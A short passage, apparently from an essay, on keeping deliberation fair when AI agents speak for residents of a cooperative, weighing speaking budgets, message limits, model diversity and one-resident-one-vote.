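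The researchers suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, such as ten turns to use at any time, although they haven't tested this. An organiser could also limit the length of messages, randomise the speaking order and run every agent on the same model. But using a single model would bring back the problem of shared errors. Organisers would probably do better to allow several models and check regularly whether any of them gave its users more influence.

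Voting protects political equality more simply. The cooperative could let agents discuss the move and draft the options, then give each resident one vote. The neighbour's agent might still argue better than the widower's, but her vote would count the same as his.
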